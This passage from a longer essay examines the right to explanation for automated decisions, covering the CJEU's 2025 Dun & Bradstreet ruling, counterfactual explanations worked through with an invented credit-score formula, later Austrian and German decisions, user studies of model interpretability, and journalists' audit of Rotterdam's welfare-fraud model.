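The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer against scores that the same rule had given to other people. According to the CJEU, the list of these scores would cover the six months before and after her own score. Richard de la Tour (2024), in his advisory opinion to the CJEU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes the list as at least 25 comparable cases that were not anonymised.

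This is a demand for fairly complete technical transparency. With the formula, her data and the values, CK could have recalculated her score or found someone to do it for her. The Vienna court believed that no one could verify the company's account without this information, and the contradiction between the two assessments gave it good reason to want verification. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

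### What the CJEU decided

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or has the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for a human to step in, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and expected consequences.

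A credit agency can have these duties even if, like Dun & Bradstreet, it did not refuse the contract. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it when deciding whether to deal with the person.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the CJEU interpreted Article 15(1)(h) in light of its purpose. People need to understand the reasons for a decision to contest it properly, so the information they receive must make that possible. The court concluded that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. Because the explanation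 must cover what was actually applied, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain any difference between the profile behind CK's refusal and the score it sent her.

A company does not satisfy this duty just by providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must explain its system even if the system is complex. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

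If a company believes that the required information includes trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

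So the person gets an explanation, while disputed technical detail goes to a reviewing body. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary by consumer lawyers, calls this only a first step, because consumers still cannot get the weightings directly. But the ruling does not forbid a company from disclosing them. The reviewing body can pass on some or all of what it receives, and Richard de la Tour saw no objection to a company volunteering its algorithm, provided the company also explains how it works.

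The CJEU's judgment does less to help people verify an explanation. Richard de la Tour wanted the explanation to be complete enough for the person to check that the stated method led to the result. The judgment does not adopt that test, though it entitles CK to see her data and the profile behind the refusal. An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false, and CK already had grounds to suspect the one she had received. In practice, it will mostly be authorities who find out whether an explanation is false, and the GDPR lets them demand any information they need to do so.

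### An invented score

An invented example shows what a person can do with a formula and what she can do with an explanation. Suppose a credit agency calculates scores as follows, and a phone company accepts anyone with 60 or more:

score = 50 + 0.4 × age − 12 × house moves in the past three years − 30 × unpaid bills

A 35-year-old with two recent moves and no unpaid bills scores 50 + 14 − 24 − 0 = 40, and the company refuses her. The agency could tell her that with no recent moves she would have scored 64 and passed. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in a person's data would have changed the decision. She can point out the mistake if the agency has confused her with somebody who moves a lot, and if the moves are real, she knows that staying put for a while will help.

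She can learn more from the formula with some arithmetic. With one move instead of two she would have scored 52, so correcting a single wrong entry would not have been enough. She can also work out how the formula affects other people. Even with no moves and no unpaid bills, an applicant needs 50 + 0.4 × age to reach 60, and so must be at least 25. An applicant with one recent move must be at least 55, and one with a single unpaid bill at least 100. In effect, the company rejects everyone under 25 and practically everyone with an unpaid bill. This is hard to see from a glance at the formula, and the counterfactual does not reveal it at all.

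With only three inputs, there are already several true counterfactuals:

| Change to her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No recent moves | 64 | Accepted |
| One recent move, aged 55 | 60 | Accepted |
| Two recent moves, aged 85 | 60 | Accepted |

A person can see that the first of these is more useful than the last, but a computer needs a rule for choosing it. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, endorses counterfactuals as a good method and refers to a 2018 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell that proposed them for this purpose. They search for the smallest change that produces the desired result. One way to measure the size of a change is to divide the change in each input by the amount that input typically varies between people, and add up the results.

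Suppose age typically varies by 12 years and the number of moves by one. Removing both moves is then a change of 2 ÷ 1 = 2, and adding 50 years is a change of 50 ÷ 12, or about 4.2. The mixed option comes to 1 + 20 ÷ 12, or about 2.7, so the agency would tell her about the moves. But if most people rarely move and the typical variation is only a third of a move, removing both moves comes to 6 and the mixed option to about 4.7. Adding 50 years, still about 4.2, is now the smallest change. A sensible designer would stop the program from suggesting changes in age, but that is also a design choice.

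There are far more choices in a model with 300 yes-or-no inputs, which allows 300 single changes, 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. The inputs may also interact. In the invented formula, a move lowers the score by 12 points whatever else is true of the applicant, but a more complicated model might subtract many points for a move if the applicant has a new job and none if the applicant is a pensioner. Advice that was correct on the day of the refusal can therefore be wrong by the time the person has followed it, even if the company has not updated its model.

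Many of these changes might have reversed the refusal, and the company chooses which ones to mention. If either a different address or a longer history with the same bank would have been enough, the company has an incentive to mention the bank. The applicant cannot tell that the company had a choice. She could not work out the alternatives from the formula either, because it has hundreds of interacting inputs, and the CJEU considered such a formula useless to her. An authority with access to the model could calculate the alternatives and ask why the company chose the one it mentioned.

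### Why people are owed reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a moral case for explanations in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people need what she calls informed self-advocacy to look after their interests in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot easily leave. They have to know how the rules work so they can plan, and why a decision went against them so they can object if it was mistaken or unfair.

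Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to an explanation of how the rules lead to decisions and what is supposed to justify those rules. Her argument fits credit scoring well, because few people can avoid having a score and most never chose the agency that calculates it. A counterfactual isn't enough to satisfy this right. The 35-year-old who learns that her house moves counted against her can plan and can correct an error in her record. But if the record is right, she has little basis for objecting until she knows how heavily the agency penalizes moves and why it thinks that people who move are less likely to pay.

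A counterfactual can also satisfy someone while hiding an unfair rule. The 35-year-old gets a clear and true answer, but it gives her no reason to suspect that the company turns away everyone under 25. This objection is weaker for applicants that young. A 24-year-old with no moves and no unpaid bills scores 59.6, and since only a different age could raise her score, any true counterfactual has to mention it. But that depends on the formula having so few inputs. If it had hundreds, the agency would probably cite one less awkward than age.

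Even an honest explanation of one person's score often cannot reveal unfairness to a group. The privacy group noyb encouraged people to request their data from CRIF, another credit agency in Austria, and more than 2,400 of them received it. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) reports, from an initial evaluation of more than 28,000 scores, that CRIF rated men significantly worse than women and city dwellers worse than people in the countryside. The people who responded to noyb are not a random sample, and the gaps do not establish that CRIF's formula uses sex or address, since the groups may differ in other ways, such as their payment records. But the gaps are a reason to ask whether CRIF's scoring is unfair to some groups, and none of these people could have found them in their own file. Kroll's worry that a right to explanation would distract from unfairness to whole groups seems only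 half right, because people can pool the data they obtain through individual rights.

### What courts and regulators have done since

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies that a general description of their methods would probably no longer be enough and that explanations had to address the individual case. Agencies that claimed information was a trade secret would have to show it to the authority, and breaches could lead to fines.

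The most specific instructions so far come from a German first-instance judgment of 29 April 2025, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). A woman had applied to one bank after another for loans of around €2,500 to €3,000, and told the regional court that the refusals made her feel like an outcast. The court ordered the credit agency to explain the scores it had supplied in response to 19 enquiries. The agency must state, for each piece of data it had used, what the score would have been without it. The court also awarded her €3,000 in damages.

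With this method and the invented formula, the 35-year-old would learn that her score would be 64 without the moves, and that leaving out unpaid bills would change nothing. The method is harder for a company to manipulate than a single counterfactual, because the company has to report on every item. It also makes a simple formula difficult to keep secret. If two moves account for 24 points, anyone can work out that each move lowers the score by 12.

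The judges anticipated one difficulty with interacting inputs. If an agency deducts 24 points once from anyone who has moved at all, leaving out either of a person's two moves doesn't change the score, so the report would list both moves as having no effect and wouldn't identify the cause of the deduction. The court therefore told the agency to group similar items that have no effect individually. Some cases would still be missed. If a house move and a new bank account each triggered the same one-off deduction, leaving out either would again change nothing, and the agency might not regard them as similar.

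In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a case that resembled CK's. A man had used a switching service to apply to Unsere Wasserkraft for electricity and gas. Within one minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. By his account, the agency KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403, on a scale where higher is worse. A later letter from the supplier suggests that it automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or more, so a score four points lower might have been accepted. After he complained, KSV1870 checked his score manually and improved it, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

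KSV1870 had sent him a list of the variables that could affect his score and told him that their effect could be positive, negative or neutral. The authority considered this description of the effects worthless because no other kind of effect is possible. The list also showed that missed payments count against people and property counts in their favour, which is common knowledge. He could not tell from this whether his data were right or what difference other data would have made.

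The authority gave both companies four weeks to provide a proper explanation that an average person can understand. The explanation must identify the specific data and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, show how each input influenced the result, and describe how the score could affect a contract. This is more than a counterfactual and closer to what Vredenburgh has in mind, although she would also want the rule justified. Such an explanation is quite feasible for a simple weighted sum, but if a model has hundreds of interacting inputs, accounting for the influence of every one makes the explanation harder for an average person to follow.

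The authority accepted that the supplier needed to automate its decisions, because the supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month and checking each by hand for half an hour would have taken about 18 full-time employees. But KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no law to rely on, so the authority prohibited it from scoring him for such automated decisions without his consent. This is a little odd, because the supplier may automatically rely on a score that KSV1870 needs the man's consent to produce automatically. When noyb (2025), which represented the man, announced the decision, it was not yet final, and noyb expected the companies to appeal.

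Regulators have also begun to fine companies that don't adequately explain automated decisions. Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892* (2025) records a fine of €492,000 that Hamburg's data protection authority imposed on a finance company in September 2025. The company's system had automatically rejected credit applications from people with good credit scores, and the company had not responded adequately when they asked why. The authority said in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025) that it had reduced the fine considerably because the company had worked hard to improve how it handled such requests.

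Austria's highest administrative court has limited who can ask for an explanation. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) annulled a ruling that had ordered a credit agency to explain a man's score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had reasoned that the agency's customers generally based their decisions on such scores. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found this insufficient because nobody had established that the mail-order company had made any particular decision about him, and a possibility that the score had harmed him was not enough. The Bayreuth court also required the woman to name actual refusals, but it then presumed that businesses that pay for scores rely on them, and left the agency to prove otherwise.

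The Austrian requirement disadvantages people who do not know whether a score has affected them. An online shop that stops offering a customer payment by invoice may never tell him that it has made a decision. The requirement also makes the right less useful for planning. Someone may want to know how an agency weighs her data so that she can put her record in order before applying for a loan, but she has no claim to that explanation under Article 15(1)(h) until a decision based on the score has gone against her.

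## Experiments that show people the inside of a model

Austria's data protection authority wants credit agencies to give explanations that an average person can understand. Researchers can test whether an explanation meets that standard by giving it to people and checking what they can then do, but they seldom do so. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7% of the papers proposing a way to generate counterfactual explanations had evaluated it with users.

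The tests that do exist have often contradicted designers' expectations. One set of experiments is especially useful because it separates the effect of seeing inside a model from the effects of everything else about it.

### Four experiments with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which left them less room to pick convenient results afterwards.

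The model was a weighted sum, like the invented credit score in the previous section. Its small version started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The large version kept those numbers and added weights for six more facts about the apartment, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both are interpretable models, simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. With one exception, the researchers used apartments for which the two versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000.

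The researchers randomly assigned people to see the small or the large version of the model, either with its weights ("clear") or as a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The model's advice was practically the same in all four presentations, so any systematic difference between the answers of the four groups with a model came from the presentation.

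For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 each. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price each time, and then went through twelve new ones. For each of these they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated three gaps:

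- Simulation error is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess of that prediction. A small one suggests that the person understands how the model works.
- Deviation is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate. A small one means that the person followed the model.
- Prediction error is the gap between the participant's estimate and the actual price.

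People should follow a model only when it is right, so the last two apartments tested whether participants would notice its mistakes. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore adds $700,000 for the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms, as much as it would for nearly doubling the floor area. A sensible person should estimate a price well below the model's.

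People who saw the small clear model were much better than the others at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the large black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because participants with a model did better than those without one but worse than the model alone.

Seeing inside the model made people's estimates worse on the traps. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment than people who could not, and their estimates for the two-bathroom apartment were further from its actual price. The group with no model gave the most accurate estimates for the two-bathroom apartment.

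On the ordinary apartments, people were worst at guessing the predictions of the large clear model. They saw all eight weights and could have calculated the predictions, yet they did worse than people who saw no weights. Presumably few did the calculation, and one weight was confusing because it lowered the price for each additional room. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, but it appeared again in their second experiment, which showed 750 new participants prices divided by ten in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The main results were the same.

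The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved towards the model's advice. Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. The average weight of the advice was about the same for the small clear model and the large black box. Labelling the black box "Human Expert" made no difference either. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting it on the traps.

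### Information overload

In the third experiment, unlike the first two, participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They had already looked at the apartment with three bathrooms and formed a view of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspected that in the earlier experiments a screen full of weights had distracted people from the apartment.

They also had a less flattering explanation of why the black-box groups had done well. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. People who could see the $350,000 weight correctly guessed that the prediction would be high. People who couldn't see it seem to have assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed too low. That low guess may have pulled their final estimate down, in which case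 they priced the apartment better partly because they were wrong about the model.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. Its 800 participants all used the two-fact model, again either clear or as a black box. For the odd apartments, half of the participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. One of these apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, so the bathrooms added three times as much to the predicted price as the floor area did.

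As before, when there was no message, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's excessive prices than the black-box group did, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people's earlier guesses. With the message, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly.

This fits the idea of information overload, but the researchers did not measure where people were looking, and the message did more than draw attention. Telling people to consider the layout would also have lowered the estimate of someone who had noticed the third bathroom but trusted how the model valued bathrooms. In the third experiment, the gap closed without any such instruction when people studied the apartments first. Together, the two results make inattention the likelier cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking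 for their own estimates first, and hiding a model's weights until users want to see them.

The researchers benefited from seeing inside the model. They could set the traps because they could see from the weight on bathrooms where the model would go wrong, and they note that this would have been much harder with a black box. They had time and were looking for a weakness, while the participants saw the same weight as they tried to price an apartment. Both groups had complete access, so the difference in what they gained from it came from their training and purpose.

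### Explanations in place of the whole model

Most people affected by a complex model would see an explanation of its output, not its weights. Röber and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in an online study in which 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group received no explanation, and another received scores for the importance of each fact about the house. The other two received counterfactual explanations, which Europe's highest court has suggested as a way to explain credit scores. A point counterfactual might state that the predicted price would pass a certain threshold if the house had 20 more square metres. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 20 to 35 more square metres.

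Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The improvement with point counterfactuals narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079), and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. These results don't quite support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. A larger study might well find that point counterfactuals help too.

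In a second round, participants saw new houses without the AI's predictions or any explanations and had to guess what the AI would predict. No group was significantly better at this. Seeing intervals had therefore helped people use the AI's predictions but not anticipate new ones. The small, clear apartment model had helped people anticipate its predictions but not use them better, so the two abilities appear to be separate.

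The interval group was also more willing to let the AI answer for them in a third round, unless the researchers hid some of the facts about the house. People were generally more accurate when they let the AI answer, so relying on it was reasonable, though the same reliance would be harmful with a worse model.

Explanations of complex models are usually approximations, and they can misrepresent the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much this matters. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a pretend AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The lines had many other peaks and valleys, so people needed a coloured heatmap to find the stretch that counted. One group saw a heatmap that covered this whole stretch, while the others saw one that had been shifted to cover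 only part of it. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, half of which they would get right by guessing.

| Overlap of heatmap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

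Correctness clearly matters, since performance fell almost to guessing when the heatmap was only 70% correct. The results were too uncertain to show whether a drop from 100% to 85% correctness had an effect. Even with a perfectly correct explanation of a very simple rule, though, many people stayed near chance. In the group with the correct heatmap, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, and only 12 of those could say what the rule was. Some of the others may have grasped it without being able to put it into words. A few participants described only the coloured areas and apparently never worked out that they should look at the line underneath.

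Participants in the study also reported whether they understood how the AI worked. This felt understanding differs from tested understanding, which people demonstrate, for example by predicting an output. Of the participants who had the least accurate heatmap, 37% agreed that they understood the AI, even though the group barely beat guessing. Of those who had the correct heatmap, 59% agreed. Felt and tested understanding were moderately related at best when the heatmap was right, and mostly unrelated when it was wrong. A credit agency that asked its customers whether an explanation was clear would therefore learn little about whether they had understood it.

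People can also read an explanation correctly but draw conclusions that do not follow from it. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation was a feature-importance chart, whose bars show how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the score. Four of the nine thought a negative bar showed which way to change that fact. One reasoned that three values must be too low because their bars were negative.

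The chart doesn't support this. Suppose a model gives its best scores to people with three credit cards. Applicants with one card and applicants with five would both see a negative bar, but the first would gain by opening an account and the second by closing one. Participants also misread counterfactuals. Seven assumed that the facts mentioned in the smallest sufficient change had mattered most to the original score.

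Showing all the explanations together on one screen did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive, and either ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already believed. Nine people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but Xuan and colleagues followed up with an online study of 316 people. Those who had seen only the feature-importance chart and a brief note about it correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from the chart. When a question couldn't be answered from it, they recognised this 28.7% of the time.

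Nearly all of this evidence comes from crowd workers who spent perhaps 15 minutes on a task in which they had no personal stake. In the apartment experiments, their pay did not depend on how well they did. A person who has been refused a loan has more reason to read carefully, knows their own circumstances, and can take the refusal letter to an adviser. But Baer and colleagues accepted only people with a university degree, so the general public might do worse. None of these experiments asked anyone to find an error in their own file or challenge a decision, which are the purposes explanations are meant to serve under European law.

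### Readers with technical training

One would most expect data scientists to benefit from seeing inside a model. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company use tools made for this purpose. Some used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can inspect each curve individually. Others used SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a complex model's prediction among its inputs.

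The model predicted from old US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers built six problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model's predictions jumped at 38, and the tools' charts showed the jump. Only four of the eleven participants remarked on it, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Another participant saw that being 38 had the strongest effect and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

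On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, including one who admitted he or she didn't fully understand what SHAP's numbers were.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in either group voiced suspicion, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as closer to ready for use than not. More experienced respondents were less easily misled. People also read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which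 supports using simple models even when the readers are professionals.

Neither part of the study included laypeople, so it doesn't show how much the data scientists' training helped them. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI, but it studied how they perceived explanations, not how well they could predict or correct a system. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Participants saw an AI agent's actions accompanied by a sentence that gave a reason, a sentence that gave none, or bare numbers, which were the agent's own estimates of how good each available action was.

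Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, but for different reasons. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), an earlier paper on the same study, reports that people with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking even when they could not fully make sense of them. People without that background took their failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the agent was intelligent. The paper points out that a dishonest company could exploit this by displaying made-up numbers. Given these findings, the CJEU's refusal to accept a bare formula as an explanation seems wise, since a formula might impress people without informing them.

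Other experts know the subject but not the software. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment with factory workers who inspected circuit boards. Heatmaps marking the area that an AI classified as faulty raised the share of defects they found from 82% to 93%. Inspectors know what a circuit board should look like, so once a heatmap directs them to the right place, they can see whether the AI is right, whereas the data scientists could not judge at a glance what a 38-year-old earned in 1994.

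*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods have mostly helped developers find faults in their models, although the US defence research agency DARPA meant them for end users. It also argues that existing methods serve no group well, including developers. The data scientists' results are consistent with both claims, because the tools helped them find some, but not all, of the planted faults. The circuit-board result suggests that the second claim is too sweeping.

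### Language models as interpreters

If laypeople can't read technical explanations, a language model might be able to translate them. Truss and colleagues tested this with 128 people, using seven charts and heatmaps from published research on subjects such as credit risk and heart attacks. Each participant saw every image both on its own and with a short text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol explaining how to read it and what it meant.

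The texts raised participants' agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Their trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier trial with 63 people and the older model GPT-4o had produced similar gains.

This is evidence only about felt understanding, because nobody had to answer a question about the charts. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible text could create an illusion of understanding. The researchers had also instructed the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text about circuit boards included the inspectors' better results. Of all seven subjects, circuit boards showed the largest rise in felt understanding. Accuracy figures may be a good reason to trust a tool, but they don't help anyone understand how it reached a decision.

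Xuan and colleagues tested what people had learned. They had first tried a chatbot that answered questions about the credit-limit model by producing a suitable chart. In interviews, the chatbot often didn't correct people's mistakes, because it never told them how they had misread the chart they already had. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that a counterfactual listed the most important facts.

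The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the chart on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and supplies a chart that can. In the online study, one group used this version, another used a version that only explained why the chart could not answer, and a third had no chatbot. Half of each group worked with the feature-importance chart and half with a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about them were different. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised as unanswerable.

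| Help before the test | Feature-importance chart | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains a chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies a suitable chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These are large gains in tested understanding. With the full chatbot, people also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of chart, which suggests they hadn't just learned that "cannot tell from this explanation" was often the right answer. But people in the chatbot groups had spent about six minutes longer on the study, and the extra practice could account for part of the improvement. Even with the best help, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

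People who used the full chatbot did not feel that the explanations were significantly easier to understand. If Xuan and colleagues had asked only about that, as companies tend to do when they survey customers, they would have missed the improvement. Truss and colleagues' ratings can't show whether their texts are just as effective or teach people nothing.

The successful chatbot also relied on experts for much of its work. Xuan and colleagues wrote the descriptions of what each chart can and cannot show, and included mistakes they had heard in their interviews. The language model interpreted the user's questions and put the answers into plain words, while ordinary software calculated the charts from the credit model. A refused applicant could get help reading a chart from a chatbot at home, but the chatbot could not produce a missing chart unless the credit agency let it query the credit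 model.

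## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

To find out how a model treats people like them, laypeople usually depend on someone who can test it. Journalists have twice tested Dutch models that selected welfare recipients for investigation. Rotterdam released its model reluctantly, and nobody could have understood it just by reading it. Amsterdam chose a model that people could read and handed over its files at once. Both cities eventually gave up their models because they could not rule out bias.

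Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to give each of them a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year, officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Some only had to hand over documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits, where investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even a small error could lead the city to cut or end someone's benefits.

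The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model with WIRED magazine. The reporters had sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, according to the newsroom's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code.

### Five hundred trees

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which consists of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is female, and each branch ends in a number. The training program builds one tree, measures its errors, builds a second tree to correct them, and so on. To score someone, the finished model runs her data through every tree, adds up the resulting numbers and converts the total into a risk score.

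Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* says the model had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions, for a total of up to 4,500. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. Another 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective judgments.

A reader could follow one person through all 500 trees and still not know how the model treated women in general, because the effect of each answer depends on the others. After the question about gender, a tree might sort women by whether they have children and men by how well they speak Dutch. Being male could then raise one person's score and lower another's.

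### What the reporters learned from each file

The city first released the code that trained the model, a list of the inputs and their relative importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, this material allowed the reporters to do a partial audit. About a year later, facing a possible court case, the city also released the trained model.

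Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. Instead it sent the reporters a web page with charts of each input. The city had accidentally included the records behind the charts in the page's source code, where the reporters found data on 12,707 people, without names or postcodes.

With the model and these records, the reporters could test one input at a time. To test gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and compared the scores. Some inputs had to change together. For example, a person with two children must also count as a parent. The reporters found more than 130 such rules. They also compared the scores of groups, such as men and women, in the unaltered data.

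The two comparisons often gave different results. The women in the data scored only 0.01 higher than the men on average, but switching gender alone produced a gap of almost 0.02. Other differences between the men and the women partly hid the effect of gender. Parents in the data were about twice as likely as other people to be in the riskiest tenth, but when the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, the share in that tenth rose only slightly above normal. Most of the difference came from other things parents have in common, such as having been in a relationship.

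Changing only gender made women 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the tenth of people with the highest risk scores. Changing all the language inputs from strong to poor Dutch made people 2.22 times as likely to be in that group. Age mattered most, and younger people received higher scores. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model's higher scores for young people were based on very few examples.

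Few of these findings could have come from the code alone:

| Finding | What the reporters needed |
|---|---|
| Any comment in one of the caseworkers' text fields counted as 1, whether it was praise or criticism | Training code or descriptions of the inputs |
| The city had written a test for bias against certain groups | Training code |
| The model was 50% better than random selection | The city's evaluations |
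| The training data included very few young people | The leaked records |
| Gender alone raised women's risk of selection | The trained model and realistic records |
| Whether the model wrongly selected women more often than men | Results of past investigations, which the city withheld |

The training code contains instructions for building trees, but not the trees themselves. With the trained model but no records, the reporters could have scored invented people, but they would not have known which combinations of facts were common. They generated artificial records that resembled the leaked ones, and these mostly gave the same results. A city could generate such records itself and release them with its model, which would avoid much of the privacy problem. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Versluis (2025) has since replicated and extended the Rotterdam model using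 Lighthouse's framework.

For general readers, the reporters turned their results into the story of "Sara", an invented single mother. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the WIRED article, starts with a typical 30-year-old man in 16,815th place on the city's list, where a higher place means a higher risk. Changing the man to a woman moves her 4,542 places closer to an investigation, and giving her two children moves her another 2,134. Places on a list are much easier to grasp than a change of 0.02 in a score. The reporters did not have the city's actual list, so they simulated one by drawing 30,000 random scores with the average and spread the city had given them. The direction of each move is therefore more certain than its size.

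The accuracy finding came from the city's own documents. Random checks in Rotterdam found rule breaches, including honest mistakes, in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" refers to the share of checks that find a breach, the model would have raised that share to about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but on that reading about two-thirds of the people the model selected would have done nothing wrong.

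The reporters established that the model selected some groups more often, but without the investigation results they could not tell whether it was wrong about those groups more often. The city did not dispute the overall findings. It said its own tests had also shown bias, and that it had changed the inputs four times before giving up.

### What a welfare recipient could have used

People on the list could already ask Rotterdam for their data, score and rank, but they could not make sense of the answers. The nonprofit Algorithm Audit asked a committee of two academics, an alderman and two people from ombudsmen's offices to consider the case. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* ("Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination"), concluded that the city could not meaningfully explain such a model to citizens, which made it practically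 impossible for them to object.

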